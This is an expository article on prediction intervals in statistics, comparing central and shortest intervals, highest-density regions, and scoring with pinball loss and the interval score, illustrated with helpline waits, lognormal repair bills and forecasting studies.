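# Coverage and width in prediction intervals: central intervals, shortest intervals and how they are scored

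## What a prediction interval promises, and why many intervals keep the same promise

A prediction interval is a range of values with a stated probability of containing a quantity not yet observed. A forecaster who gives 14 to 19 degrees as a 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's highest temperature puts the chance of a temperature outside that range at one in ten. National weather centres issue such ranges for temperature and rainfall, epidemiologists issued them for COVID-19, and organisers of forecasting competitions ask entrants for them, as Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) note in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*. They are popular partly because a range is easier to explain than a full list of probabilities. Users want the interval to contain the outcome as often as the forecaster said it would, and to be narrow enough to act on. These aims conflict because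 the simplest way to include more outcomes is to widen the range.

A prediction interval gives a range for one future outcome, such as the next caller's wait on a telephone helpline. Individual waits vary, so the interval will not shrink to a point however much data we collect. A confidence interval does narrow toward a single value as data accumulate, because it gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average wait.

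### Distributions, densities and quantiles

Most people who call a helpline get through within minutes, and a few wait half an hour or more. Nobody knows how long the next caller will wait, but a forecaster with good records can assign a probability to every range of waiting times. Together, these probabilities form a forecast distribution. Suppose the chance of waiting longer than x minutes is e^(−x/10), which is an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes.

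The density of a distribution describes how concentrated the probability is around each value. When it is plotted as a curve, the area under the curve over any range is the probability of that range. On the helpline, the density is highest at zero and falls steadily. The range from 0 to 5 minutes holds 39% of the probability, while the range from 25 to 30 minutes holds 3%. A distribution like this, with a long tail on only one side, is called skewed.

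A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. Half of all callers wait less than 6.9 minutes, so 6.9 is the 50% quantile, or median. The 5% quantile is about half a minute and the 95% quantile about 30 minutes. Let F(x) be the probability of an outcome no larger than x. The quantile q(p) is then the value at which F equals p. For the helpline, q(p) = −10 ln(1 − p).

### Coverage, width, sharpness and calibration

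An interval's nominal coverage is the probability the forecaster gives that it will contain the outcome. It is usually written 1 − α, where α is the allowed probability of a miss, so a 90% interval has α = 10%. Empirical coverage is the share of past intervals that contained the outcome. If 870 of a forecaster's last 1,000 intervals did, the empirical coverage is 87%. An interval's width is its upper end minus its lower end.

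Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, which for an interval means how narrow it is. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. According to the conference abstract *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004), events that a forecaster gives probability p should happen a fraction p of the time. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured as soon as they come out, but checking calibration requires the outcomes. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns against relying on either alone, because a calibrated forecast can be uninformative and a sharp forecast without calibration does not deserve trust.

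A range with no limits always contains the outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) uses this as its example of a trivial predictor, one that achieves coverage but helps nobody. If the target is 90%, a check for exact agreement would expose this range, because its coverage is 100%. But a forecaster can pass that check by issuing the unlimited range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time, which gives an empirical coverage of exactly 90%. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, also caution that a method can achieve coverage in trivial ways and therefore needs other guarantees. They study conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust intervals on past or held-out data until they reach the nominal coverage. They report that adaptive conformal inference, a well-known method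 for data arriving over time, sometimes outputs infinite or empty sets.

Width also fails as a test. The narrowest possible forecast puts all its probability on a single value, and Pohle (2020) observes in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that such a forecast is perfectly sharp however far that value is from the outcome.

Simply adding a penalty for width to a reward for coverage doesn't help much either. Suppose the helpline's manager adds 0.05 points to a forecaster's score for each minute of width and subtracts one point for every hit, with the lowest total winning. The range from 0 to 23 minutes contains 90% of waits, so it scores 23 × 0.05 − 0.9, or about 0.25 points on average. The single point "exactly 7 minutes" has no width and practically never hits, so it scores about zero and wins. A penalty of 0.03 per minute would put the proper interval ahead,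 but the point would win again if waits were recorded in seconds and the penalty stayed at 0.03 per unit. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) works through the same problem for a bell-shaped distribution and calls it Casella's paradox, after one of the statisticians who described it in 1993. For any fixed penalty per unit of width, the worthless point forecast wins if the outcomes are spread widely enough. The interval score, which most forecasters now use, avoids this by penalizing a miss in proportion to its distance from the interval.

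### One coverage, many intervals

Suppose now that the forecaster has the distribution exactly right and wants a 90% interval. There is still a choice to make. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, set out the general recipe: pick a level β between 0 and α, put the lower end at the quantile q(β), and put the upper end at the quantile q(β + 1 − α). The probability below the upper end is β + 1 − α, the probability below the lower end is β, and the difference is what lies between them:

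(β + 1 − α) − β = 1 − α.

The β cancels, so its value makes no difference to the coverage. It decides how the forecaster divides the allowed misses, with β of them falling below the interval and α − β above it. On the helpline, with α = 10%, the recipe gives these ranges among others:

| β (callers below the range) | Callers above the range | 90% interval, in minutes | Width, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
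| 0% | 10% | 0 to 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 2.5% | 7.5% | 0.3 to 25.9 | 25.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 to 30.0 | 29.4 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.8 to 36.9 | 36.1 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.9 to 46.1 | 45.1 |
| 10% | 0% | 1.1 upwards | unlimited |

The widths come from the unrounded ends. Every row is a true 90% interval for the same caller, and the narrowest is about half as wide as the one at β = 9%. Moving the lower end by less than a minute moves the upper end by more than twenty minutes, because probability is dense near zero and thin in the tail.

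The label "90%" therefore does not specify which quantiles the forecaster used. In a paper devoted to this problem, Askanazi and colleagues consider a researcher who has two long series of 90% intervals and the matching outcomes, and must decide which series is better without knowing either forecaster's quantiles. They conclude that the problem is difficult and perhaps has no solution.

### Central, shortest and modal intervals

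Forecasters need some further rule to settle on one range, and Brehmer and Gneiting distinguish three that are in use.

The central interval, also called equal-tailed, splits the misses evenly, so β = α/2. For the helpline it runs from 0.5 to 30 minutes, with one caller in twenty below it and one in twenty above. It is by far the most common choice, and people often mean it when they say "the 90% interval". Allen and colleagues point out that, to be calibrated, a central interval needs the outcome to fall below the lower end with probability α/2 and above the upper end with probability α/2, as well as correct overall coverage. If a forecaster's 90% central intervals miss ten times in a hundred, with the outcome always above the upper end, their coverage is correct but both ends are too low.

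The shortest interval is the narrowest single range that contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. For the helpline, it is 0 to 23 minutes, the top row of the table, because the density is highest at zero. There can be more than one shortest interval. If a delivery is equally likely to arrive at any moment within an hour, every stretch of 54 minutes inside that hour is a shortest 90% interval.

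For a modal interval, the forecaster fixes the width instead of the probability and looks for the range of that width most likely to contain the outcome. A caller with ten minutes to spare might ask which ten-minute window is most likely to include the time when somebody answers. The window from 0 to 10 minutes has a probability of 63%, against 38% for the window from 5 to 15. Because the width is chosen independently of the forecast, only the probability reflects how uncertain the outcome is. Modal intervals are still closely related to shortest intervals. The most probable 23-minute window for the helpline is 0 to 23 minutes, which is also the shortest interval with that probability.

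When the density is symmetric around a single peak, like the bell curve, the central and shortest intervals are identical, which is one reason many users never come across the distinction. When the distribution is skewed, the two intervals surround different points. Askanazi and colleagues show this by shrinking the coverage towards zero, so that the central interval closes in on the median and the shortest interval on the mode, the value where the density peaks. For the helpline, the median is a wait of 6.9 minutes and the mode is no wait at all.

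The definition of the shortest interval says "at least" because whole-number outcomes may not allow the exact coverage required. Brehmer and Gneiting take a count that equals 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. No range of these values has a coverage of exactly 85%, so the forecaster has to go up to 90%. Even the central 80% interval is ambiguous, because 0 and 1 both qualify as the 10% quantile, and 2 and 3 both qualify as the 90% quantile. This gives four possible ranges, with coverage from 80% for "1 to 2" to 100% for "0 to 3".

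### Sharpness subject to calibration

The most influential proposal for weighing width against coverage comes from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). It recommends that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means considering only forecasts whose probabilities match the observed frequencies and choosing the most concentrated of them.

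They used a simulation to show why the second half is necessary. Ten thousand times, they drew a centre at random from a bell curve around zero, then drew the outcome from a bell curve around that centre. They compared four imaginary forecasters. The "ideal" one sees the centre and issues the correct curve. The "climatological" one ignores the centre and issues the same broad curve every time. The "unfocused" one sees the centre but blends in a second curve that is one unit too high or too low. The last, modelled on an example by the meteorologist Hamill, always issues a wrong curve, which is half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or too spread out.

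| Forecaster | Empirical coverage of central 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

The four forecasters' intervals have nearly the same coverage, but the ideal forecaster's are clearly the narrowest. Ignoring the centre makes the intervals about 40% wider.

Gneiting and colleagues also compared three methods for predicting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, over 5,136 forecasts. The method that used readings from other weather towers nearby had central 90% intervals that averaged 5.31 metres per second wide and covered 88.4% of outcomes. A standard time-series method covered 90.4% with an average width of 6.55. They ranked the narrower method first, and it also did better on a score for the whole forecast distribution.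 A user who treated calibration as a strict requirement would have had to reject that method and accept intervals 23% wider. Askanazi and colleagues object to the strict reading because it treats any shortfall in coverage as disqualifying and cannot rank two forecasters who both fall a little short.

The principle gives no way to weigh miscalibration against information in such cases, and a later proof did not supply one. Gneiting and colleagues had stated the principle as a conjecture, in deliberately loose terms. According to Pohle, Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for forecasts that meet a demanding standard, under which the outcomes that follow any given forecast have the distribution in that forecast. Few forecasters meet this standard. Pohle's own example reuses the random centre from the simulation. One forecaster sees the centre with added noise and treats the noisy value as exact, while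 another ignores it and always predicts zero. Only the second is calibrated, yet with a noise variance of 0.5 the first has a mean squared error of 1.5 against the second's 2. The ranking flips once the noise variance exceeds 1. Choosing between the two depends on how much miscalibration the extra information is worth, but the condition "subject to calibration" excludes miscalibrated forecasts from the comparison.

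For a single interval, a further gap remains even when the forecast distribution is exactly right, because the choice of interval depends on how calibration is defined. Gneiting and colleagues measured sharpness by the width of central intervals throughout, which is reasonable for comparing forecasters but fixes β in advance. If their principle is applied to the helpline's intervals themselves, and calibration means only that 90% of waits fall inside, the best interval is the shortest one, from 0 to 23 minutes. Askanazi and colleagues describe this preference for the shortest correctly calibrated interval as the common prescription. The definition that Allen and colleagues use requires 5% of waits on either side. Under that definition the same range is miscalibrated, since no caller waits less than zero minutes and 10% wait more than 23. Only the central interval then qualifies, and it is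 more than six minutes wider.

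## Why the central interval is too wide when the distribution is skewed

The helpline's central 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30.0 minutes, and its shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23.0. The central interval is 6.4 minutes wider because the density is much higher at its lower end than at its upper end. At a wait of x minutes, the density is f(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x/10) per minute, which is 0.095 at the lower end and 0.005, or one-nineteenth as much, at the upper end.

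### Trading probability between the ends

Suppose the forecaster moves the lower end down until the interval takes in one more percentage point of callers, and moves the upper end down until it leaves out one more. Coverage is still 90%. The first move adds only 0.10 minutes because many callers have waits near zero, and the second removes 1.82 minutes because few callers wait around half an hour, so the interval narrows by 1.72 minutes. Repeating both moves narrows it by another 1.4 minutes, then 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The reductions get smaller because waits are more common near the upper end as it moves down. After five rounds, no callers remain below the interval, and its width has fallen from 29.4 minutes to 23.0.

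The general rule takes a few lines. An interval with probability β below it runs from l = q(β) to u = q(β + 1 − α). Where the density is f, a small extra amount of probability p takes up a stretch of length p/f. So if β rises slightly, the upper end moves up at the rate 1/f(u), the lower end moves up at the rate 1/f(l), and the width changes at the rate

1/f(u) − 1/f(l).

When the lower end is the denser one, this is positive, and the forecaster narrows the interval by reducing β. When the upper end is denser, raising β narrows it. The trade stops paying when

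f(l) = f(u).

Askanazi and colleagues reach this equal-density condition by minimising u − l subject to F(u) − F(l) = 1 − α. The standard method for such problems attaches a price λ to the constraint and looks for the ends at which

(u − l) − λ[F(u) − F(l) − (1 − α)]

stops changing. Its derivative with respect to u is zero when λf(u) = 1, and its derivative with respect to l is zero when λf(l) = 1, so the two densities must be equal. The price λ is the width that one more unit of probability costs. At a density of 0.01 per minute, another percentage point of coverage costs about a minute.

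The condition only finds candidates. Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, point out that the minimum can also sit at an extreme, with all the misses on one side (β = 0 or β = α). This happens with the helpline, because its density falls all the way from zero. The lower end is always the denser one, so the forecaster can keep shortening the interval by reducing β until it reaches zero. The interval then runs from 0 to 23.0 minutes. The densities at its ends are 0.1 and 0.01, still ten to one, but the lower end can't usefully move any further because nobody waits less than zero minutes. Brehmer and Gneiting show that for any density that falls steadily from zero, the shortest interval runs from 0 to the quantile q(1 − α), whereas the lower end of the central interval always lies above zero.

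### Sliding the interval

The same trade has an exact form in terms of an interval's centre m and its radius h, which is half the width. For a given centre, only one radius gives the required coverage. Su, Zhou and Luo (2026), in *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, who use the result to build shorter intervals from data, show how that radius responds when the centre moves:

change in h per unit change in m = − [f(m + h) − f(m − h)] / [f(m + h) + f(m − h)].

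The numerator is the probability gained at the upper end minus the probability lost at the lower end as the interval slides to the right. The denominator is the probability gained at both ends as the interval widens. If sliding adds probability, the radius has to shrink to bring coverage back to 1 − α, and the ratio gives the amount. Su and colleagues state the formula for a slightly smoothed density, which removes any jumps.

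For the helpline's central interval the formula gives (0.095 − 0.005) / (0.095 + 0.005) = 0.9, so sliding the centre one minute to the left shortens the radius by about 0.9 minutes and the width by about 1.8. The lower end drops by only 0.1 minutes, while the upper end, where the density is low, drops by 1.9. The shortest interval starts at zero, where the ratio is still 0.82. If the centre slides any further left, the lower end passes below zero, where there is no density. The ratio then jumps to −1 and each minute of sliding adds a minute to the radius, so the radius has a sharp corner at its minimum.

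### A repair bill with an equal-density solution

In the second example, both ends of the interval can move freely. The cost of a repair, in thousands of dollars, follows the standard lognormal distribution, so its natural logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The median cost is $1,000 and the density peaks at $368. The central 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645 in logarithms, or from $193 to $5,180, a width of $4,987. The density at the lower end is 27 times the density at the upper end.

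To find the shortest interval, write a and b for the logarithms of its two ends. The lognormal density at x is the bell curve's height at ln x, divided by x. Setting this equal at the two ends gives

a²/2 + a = b²/2 + b,

and since a and b differ, a + b must equal −2. The two logarithms therefore lie at the same distance on either side of −1, the logarithm of the peak. Coverage of 90% fixes that distance at 2.284, so a = −3.284 and b = 1.284. The shortest interval runs from $37 to $3,613. Its width is $3,575, or 28% less than the central interval's, compared with a 22% saving on the helpline. The density is 0.048 per thousand dollars at both ends.

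The misses are split almost as unevenly as on the helpline. About one bill in 2,000 falls below $37, and just under one in ten exceeds $3,613.

### Highest-density regions

The equal-density condition can be pictured by plotting the density and lowering a horizontal line from its peak until the values where the curve is above the line hold 90% of the probability. Those values form the highest-density region. Scrucca's *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels*, the documentation of a software function, restates the statistician Rob Hyndman's 1996 definition, in which the region contains every value whose density is at least some threshold, set as high as possible while the region still holds probability 1 − α or more. On the helpline, the threshold for 90% is 0.01 per minute, and every wait up to 23.0 minutes meets it.

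O'Neill (2022) proves in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions* that no region with the same coverage is smaller than the highest-density region. Any other region with the same probability must leave out part of the highest-density region and replace it with values from outside. The omitted and added parts hold equal probability, but the density is at or above the threshold in the omitted part and below it in the added part, so the added part must be longer. When the density has a single peak, the highest-density region is a single interval, so it is also the shortest interval with that coverage.

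O'Neill distinguishes two ways to compute the shortest region. In the "up-down" method, which Hyndman used, the forecaster guesses a density threshold, measures the coverage of the resulting region, and adjusts the threshold. This works for any shape, but it usually relies on evaluating the density on a grid of points, which introduces error and can miss a remote peak. In the "left-right" method, the forecaster holds the coverage fixed, slides the lower end, finds the matching upper end from the quantile function, and keeps the narrowest interval. This is more accurate if the forecaster knows the general shape beforehand, so O'Neill sorts the common distributions by shape. For densities that only rise or only fall, such as the exponential, one end of the interval is at the edge of the possible values, so no search is needed. For single-peaked densities, such as the lognormal, a search over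 one end is enough.

### How much width is at stake

If a density is symmetric with a single peak, the central interval is already the shortest, because the density is equal at its two ends. As skew increases, the shortest interval becomes narrower relative to the central one. A lognormal distribution, for example, becomes more skewed as the standard deviation of the logarithm increases. When that standard deviation is 0.25, the shortest 90% interval is only 3% narrower than the central one. It is 11% narrower at 0.5, 28% narrower at 1, as in the repair bill example, and 52% narrower at 2.

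De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Mean-Tilted Intervals*, place central and shortest intervals in one family and identify each member by the average of the values inside it. On the helpline, the average wait is 8.3 minutes for callers inside the central 80% interval and 6.0 for those inside the shortest, against 10 for all callers. For mild skew, they derive an approximation in which both averages fall below the overall mean in proportion to the skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry that is 0 for the bell curve and 2 for the exponential. The shortfall is three times as large for the shortest interval as for the central one. The approximation is close to their exact values for distributions near the bell curve. At a skewness of 0.5, for instance, the shortfall is 0.140 standard deviations for the shortest interval and 0.047 for the central one.

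Skewness alone does not determine how much shorter the shortest interval is than the central one. In De Leon and colleagues' calculations, the difference is about the same for a distribution confined between 0 and 1 with a skewness of 0.6 as for one unbounded above with a skewness of 1.0. The exponential distribution also departs from the approximation, because its shortest interval starts at zero.

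The gain also changes with the coverage, in a way that depends on how thick the tail is. The table gives the percentage by which the shortest interval is narrower than the central one. Its last column is for a very heavy-tailed loss, which exceeds x with probability 1/x for any x of at least 1.

| Nominal coverage | Helpline wait (exponential) | Repair bill (lognormal) | Heavy-tailed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
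| 50% | 36.9% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 26.8% | 31.4% | 55.0% |
| 90% | 21.8% | 28.3% | 52.5% |
| 95% | 18.2% | 25.8% | 51.3% |
| 99% | 13.0% | 21.7% | 50.3% |

Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, traces the difference to how far the upper end moves when the probability above it halves. This is roughly the change from the shortest interval, which leaves nearly all of α above it, to the central interval, which leaves α/2. On the helpline, each halving adds 6.9 minutes, a shrinking fraction of the width as the interval lengthens. For the heavy-tailed loss, each halving doubles the upper end, so the central interval stays about twice as wide as the shortest however high the coverage. Wang shows more generally that, with a heavy upper tail, the central interval is 2^ξ times as wide as the shortest in the limit of small α, where ξ measures the heaviness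 of the tail and equals 1 in this example. For the lognormal, which lies between the two cases, the relative gain from using the shortest interval vanishes as coverage rises, but very slowly.

If both tails are heavy, shifting all the misses to one side is a mistake. Let c be the share of the misses above the interval, and γ the size of the lower tail relative to the upper one. For small α, Wang finds that the width is proportional to

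c^(−ξ) + γ(1 − c)^(−ξ).

The width grows without limit as c, the share of misses above the interval, approaches 0 or 1. The best share is c = 1 / (1 + γ^(1/(ξ+1))), where γ is the size of the lower tail relative to the upper, and it equals one half only when γ = 1. When ξ = 1 and the lower tail is twice the size of the upper, the best share is 41%, and the central interval is only 3% too wide. When the lower tail is one tenth the size of the upper, the central interval is 27% too wide. In Wang's simulations of the first case at α = 1%, central intervals had a typical width of 6.23 (in units of the upper tail's size), against 6.02 for intervals that used an estimated best share. Intervals that put almost all the misses above had a typical width of about 2,840.

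Real data can be skewed enough to make equal-tailed intervals much wider than necessary. Wang predicted the total claims on 24,944 French motor insurance policies and the final size of 72,685 American wildfires. Half of the fires burned about a third of an acre or less, but one in a thousand burned more than 22,957 acres. At 95% nominal coverage, splitting the remaining 5% between the tails to minimize width gave claim intervals 0.605 times as long as the equal-tailed ones, and both kinds covered about 95% of the outcomes. The fire intervals were 0.416 times as long, but this somewhat overstates their advantage. The equal-tailed intervals covered 97.7% of the fires, against 95.4% for the shorter ones, so they were wider than 95% coverage required.

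A forecaster who uses the same tail share for every case can still produce intervals that are too wide. Suppose half the cases have a heavy upper tail and half have a heavy lower tail. Wang proves that, as α goes to zero, any common share leaves at least one group with intervals at least 2^ξ times their shortest width. Equal tails reach that bound, so the central interval is the best common compromise. To shorten the intervals for both groups, the forecaster has to choose the share separately for each.

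### What the shortest interval costs

The shortest interval is narrower because it leaves out more of the long upper tail. One caller in ten waits longer than its upper end of 23 minutes, and those callers wait 33 minutes on average. For someone who treats the upper end as a reasonable worst case, waits exceed it twice as often when the forecaster switches from the central interval to the shortest, though both are 90% intervals. The same switch lowers a prudent repair budget from $5,180 to $3,613. The effect appears in practice in Wang's insurance intervals, where 4.9% of claims fell above the interval and 0.02% below.

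The central interval has the opposite fault of cutting off waits of under half a minute, where the density is highest. Liu, Gelman and Zheng strongly prefer the shortest interval when the peak sits at the edge of the possible values, because the central one then excludes a range that the forecast supports. They add that statisticians treated highest-density intervals as the standard before simulation became routine, and they suspect that statisticians later came to prefer central intervals in large part because they are easier to compute. Which fault is worse depends on how much harm a miss does in each direction. When the user has asked for specific probabilities for the two kinds of miss, Wang advises forecasters to keep them fixed and not change them to get a narrower interval.

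Another drawback of the shortest interval is that it depends on the scale of measurement. The logarithm of the repair bill follows a bell curve, so on that scale the central interval is the shortest, with a width of 3.29. The shortest dollar interval, from $37 to $3,613, has a width of 4.57 in logarithms, 39% more. Its upper end is 96 times its lower end, while for the central interval the factor is 27. A forecaster can reasonably measure width in dollars or as a ratio, and the choice determines which interval is narrower.

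The change is larger for the helpline. The logarithm of the waiting time has its long tail on the left, because a few callers get through almost instantly. Its shortest 90% interval, converted back into minutes, runs from 0.8 to 39.3 and leaves 8% of callers below it and only 2% above. The shortest interval for the same forecast is 0 to 23 minutes when width is measured in minutes and 0.8 to 39 minutes when it is measured on the log scale. Switching from minutes to seconds does not change the interval, because it multiplies every width by the same factor, but taking squares, logarithms or reciprocals can. The central interval is 0.5 to 30 minutes on any of these scales, because a quantile of the waiting time turns into the matching quantile of its logarithm. Brehmer and Gneiting count this among the reasons for preferring the central interval. Anyone who reports a shortest interval has to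 choose a scale on which width means something to the user, such as minutes for a caller on hold.

The central interval can also be too wide when the density has several peaks. In a long game of coin tosses, the share of the time that one player spends in the lead has a U-shaped density: leading almost always or almost never is much more likely than leading half the time. The density is symmetric, and the central 90% interval, from 0.6% to 99.4% of the time, has equal density at its ends. Yet it is the widest 90% interval in the recipe, because shifting it in either direction takes in a denser stretch at one end than it gives up at the other. The shortest single interval is 0 to 97.6%, or its mirror image from 2.4% to 100%. The highest-density region leaves out only the middle, where the outcome is least likely. It runs from 0 to 42.2% and from 57.8% to 100%, a total length of 84.4 percentage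 points, but the user has to work with two ranges instead of one. Hyndman (1995), in *Highest‐density forecast regions for nonlinear and non‐normal time series models*, proposed such regions for forecasts with lopsided or many-peaked densities, where a range placed evenly around the mean can be a poor summary.

Whole-number outcomes can have equal probabilities. The total of two dice falls between 4 and 10 with probability 30/36, or 83.3%. To reach 85%, the forecaster must add a 3 or an 11, which are equally likely, so "3 to 10" and "4 to 11" are both shortest intervals, each with coverage of 88.9%. The threshold rule admits both values because they are equally likely, which produces "3 to 11", with coverage of 94.4%. O'Neill shows that this overshoot arises wherever many outcomes share the same density. A delivery equally likely at any moment of an hour is an extreme case, since the highest-density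 region is the whole hour for any nominal coverage. O'Neill's companion paper, *Smallest covering regions and highest density regions for discrete distributions* (2022), compares the search for the smallest region in whole-number data to the knapsack problem, the puzzle of choosing the best set of items to fit in a bag. The search is harder when the list of possible values is infinite.

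## How the interval score and pinball loss work

Each end of an interval is a forecast of a quantile, so a score for intervals can start from a score for a single quantile. The usual score for a quantile is pinball loss, also called the quantile score.

### Pinball loss

Suppose the helpline's manager wants to know the wait that nine callers in ten will not exceed. If the forecaster answers q and the next caller waits y minutes, the pinball loss at level p = 0.9 is

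p(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y < q.

The pinball loss here is 0.9 points for each minute by which the wait exceeds the forecast and 0.1 points for each minute by which it falls short. A forecast of 23 minutes therefore has a loss of 9 points if the caller waits 33 minutes, but only 1 point if the caller waits 13. If the two rates were equal, the forecaster would minimize the expected loss by reporting the median. Because the first rate is nine times the second, the expected loss is smallest when waits below the forecast are nine times as common as waits above it, which happens at the 90% quantile.

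The proof takes a few lines. With density f, the expected loss of a forecast q is

p ∫ (y − q) f(y) dy over y > q, plus (1 − p) ∫ (q − y) f(y) dy over y < q.

Now raise q slightly. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above the forecast, and the loss falls at the rate p. With probability F(q) it lies below, and the loss rises at the rate 1 − p. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

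(1 − p)F(q) − p(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − p.

This rate is zero when F(q) = p, which means q is the true p-quantile. Because F rises with q, the rate is negative below the quantile and positive above it, so the expected loss is smallest at the quantile. On the helpline, the expected loss at level 0.9 is 2.73 for a forecast of 15 minutes, 2.30 for the true quantile of 23.0 minutes, and 2.50 for an overcautious forecast of 30 minutes.

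A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Pinball loss is proper for quantiles. *Evaluating quantile assessments* (2009) shows that scores designed for probabilities create the wrong incentives when used for quantiles. It recommends a family of scores that, like pinball loss, increase linearly with the error.

Some definitions of the pinball loss, such as the one in the R function *quantile_score*, are twice the one given above, so that the loss at the median equals the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The doubling doesn't change how forecasts rank at a given quantile level, but it matters when comparing scores from different programs.

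### The interval score

For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,

and simply the width, u − l, if the outcome falls inside. Robert Winkler published it in 1972, and many authors call it the Winkler score. At 90% coverage 2/α is 20, so a miss costs 20 points for every unit of distance between the outcome and the nearer end.

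Allen and colleagues write the same score as 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for the lower end at level α/2 and one for the upper end at level 1 − α/2. When the outcome y is inside the interval, the loss is (α/2)(y − l) for the lower end l and (α/2)(u − y) for the upper end u. These add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval's width.

If the outcome is above the interval, the pinball loss is still (α/2)(y − l) for the lower end, but it is now (1 − α/2)(y − u) for the upper end. The total is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus (2/α)(y − u), as in the formula. The calculation for an outcome below the interval is symmetric.

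The interval score is smallest on average when the forecaster reports the true central interval, because each pinball loss is smallest on average at its own quantile. Each loss depends on only one end of the interval, so the forecaster can choose the two ends separately.

### Scoring single waits

The table scores the helpline's central and shortest 90% intervals on five possible waits.

| Wait, in minutes | Central interval, 0.5 to 30.0 | Shortest interval, 0 to 23.0 |
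|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35.7 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 29.4 | 23.0 |
| 25 | 29.4 | 62.5 |
| 35 | 130.3 | 262.5 |
| 60 | 630.3 | 762.5 |

A 10-minute wait falls inside both intervals, so each score is just the interval's width. A wait of 0.2 minutes is 0.31 minutes below the central interval, which adds 6.3 points to that interval's score. A wait of 35 minutes is 5.0 minutes above the central interval and 12.0 minutes above the shortest one, which adds 101 points to the central interval's score and 239 to the shortest one's.

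The shortest interval has the lower score for waits up to about 23.3 minutes, which covers 90% of callers. Its advantage is usually 6.4 points, the difference in width. For waits over 30 minutes, the central interval's score is 132 points lower, and the shortest interval's rare large losses give the central interval the better average.

### What an extra minute of width buys

Suppose the forecaster raises the upper end of a 90% interval by one minute. This adds one point of width for every caller and removes 20 points of penalty for each caller who still waits longer than the new end. Starting from 23.0 minutes, where 10% of callers wait longer, the extra minute adds 1 point per caller and removes nearly 2 on average. At 30.0 minutes, where 5% wait longer, it adds and removes about the same amount. At 36.9 minutes, where only 2.5% wait longer, it adds 1 point and removes about half a point.

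Extending one end of the interval therefore improves the expected score as long as more than one outcome in 20 lies beyond that end. The multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval because such an interval should leave 5% of outcomes on each side. A 95% interval should leave 2.5%, or one outcome in 40, so its multiplier is 40. For a 99% interval it is 200. If a competition asked for 95% intervals but kept the multiplier at 20, entrants would get their best expected scores by submitting 90% intervals.

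The best position for an end depends on how many outcomes lie beyond it, not on how far beyond it they lie. If every wait over 30 minutes exceeded 30 minutes by twice as much, the average score would rise, but the best upper end would still be 30 minutes.

Several intervals can have the same expected interval score, because widening an interval sometimes adds exactly as much width as it removes in expected penalty. Brehmer and Gneiting use the example of a count from 0 to 3, whose four central 80% intervals all have an expected score of 3. The interval "1 to 2" has a width of 1 and an expected penalty of 2, while "0 to 3" has a width of 3 and no penalty. Each extreme value has a 10% chance and the penalty multiplier is 10, so extending "1 to 2" by one unit at either end adds 1 to the width and removes 1 from the expected penalty. This proper score therefore gives forecasters no reason to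 choose the narrowest of the four.

Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, predicted the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors up to 24 hours ahead, with central 90% intervals. One model, trained mostly on data from a period when the cluster was less busy, gave intervals that averaged 5.4 kilowatts wide and covered 63.4% of outcomes. A neural network that took the current load into account gave intervals that averaged 10.9 kilowatts wide and covered 87.6%. The wider intervals had the better interval score, 18.6 against 25.9, because the extra 5.5 kilowatts of width reduced the penalty for missed outcomes by 12.8.

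But widening intervals doesn't always improve the score. When Yao and colleagues corrected the neural network's intervals using its recent errors, the average width rose from 10.9 to 12.6 kilowatts. Coverage rose only from 87.6% to 87.8% and the penalty fell by about 0.1 points, so the score worsened to 20.2. Coverage was still below 90%, but most of the added width was where few outcomes fell.

Penalizing misses by their distance from the interval also removes Casella's paradox, in which a worthless point forecast scores better than a valid interval. The forecast "exactly 7 minutes" has zero width, but at 20 points per minute of error it scores 139 on average, more than three times as much as the range from 0 to 23 minutes. Recording waits in seconds multiplies both scores by 60, so their order doesn't change.

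### Unequal costs and non-central intervals

The standard score charges the same rate for misses on either side. The general version, which Askanazi and colleagues use, has a rate λ_l for outcomes below the interval and a rate λ_u for outcomes above it:

(u − l) + λ_l(l − y) if y < l, or (u − l) + λ_u(y − u) if y > u.

The reasoning about an extra minute of width works for each end separately. Raising the upper end stops paying when the probability above it has fallen to 1/λ_u, and lowering the lower end stops paying when the probability below it has fallen to 1/λ_l. The best ends are therefore the 1/λ_l quantile and the 1 − 1/λ_u quantile. Their coverage is 1 − α if

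1/λ_l + 1/λ_u = α.

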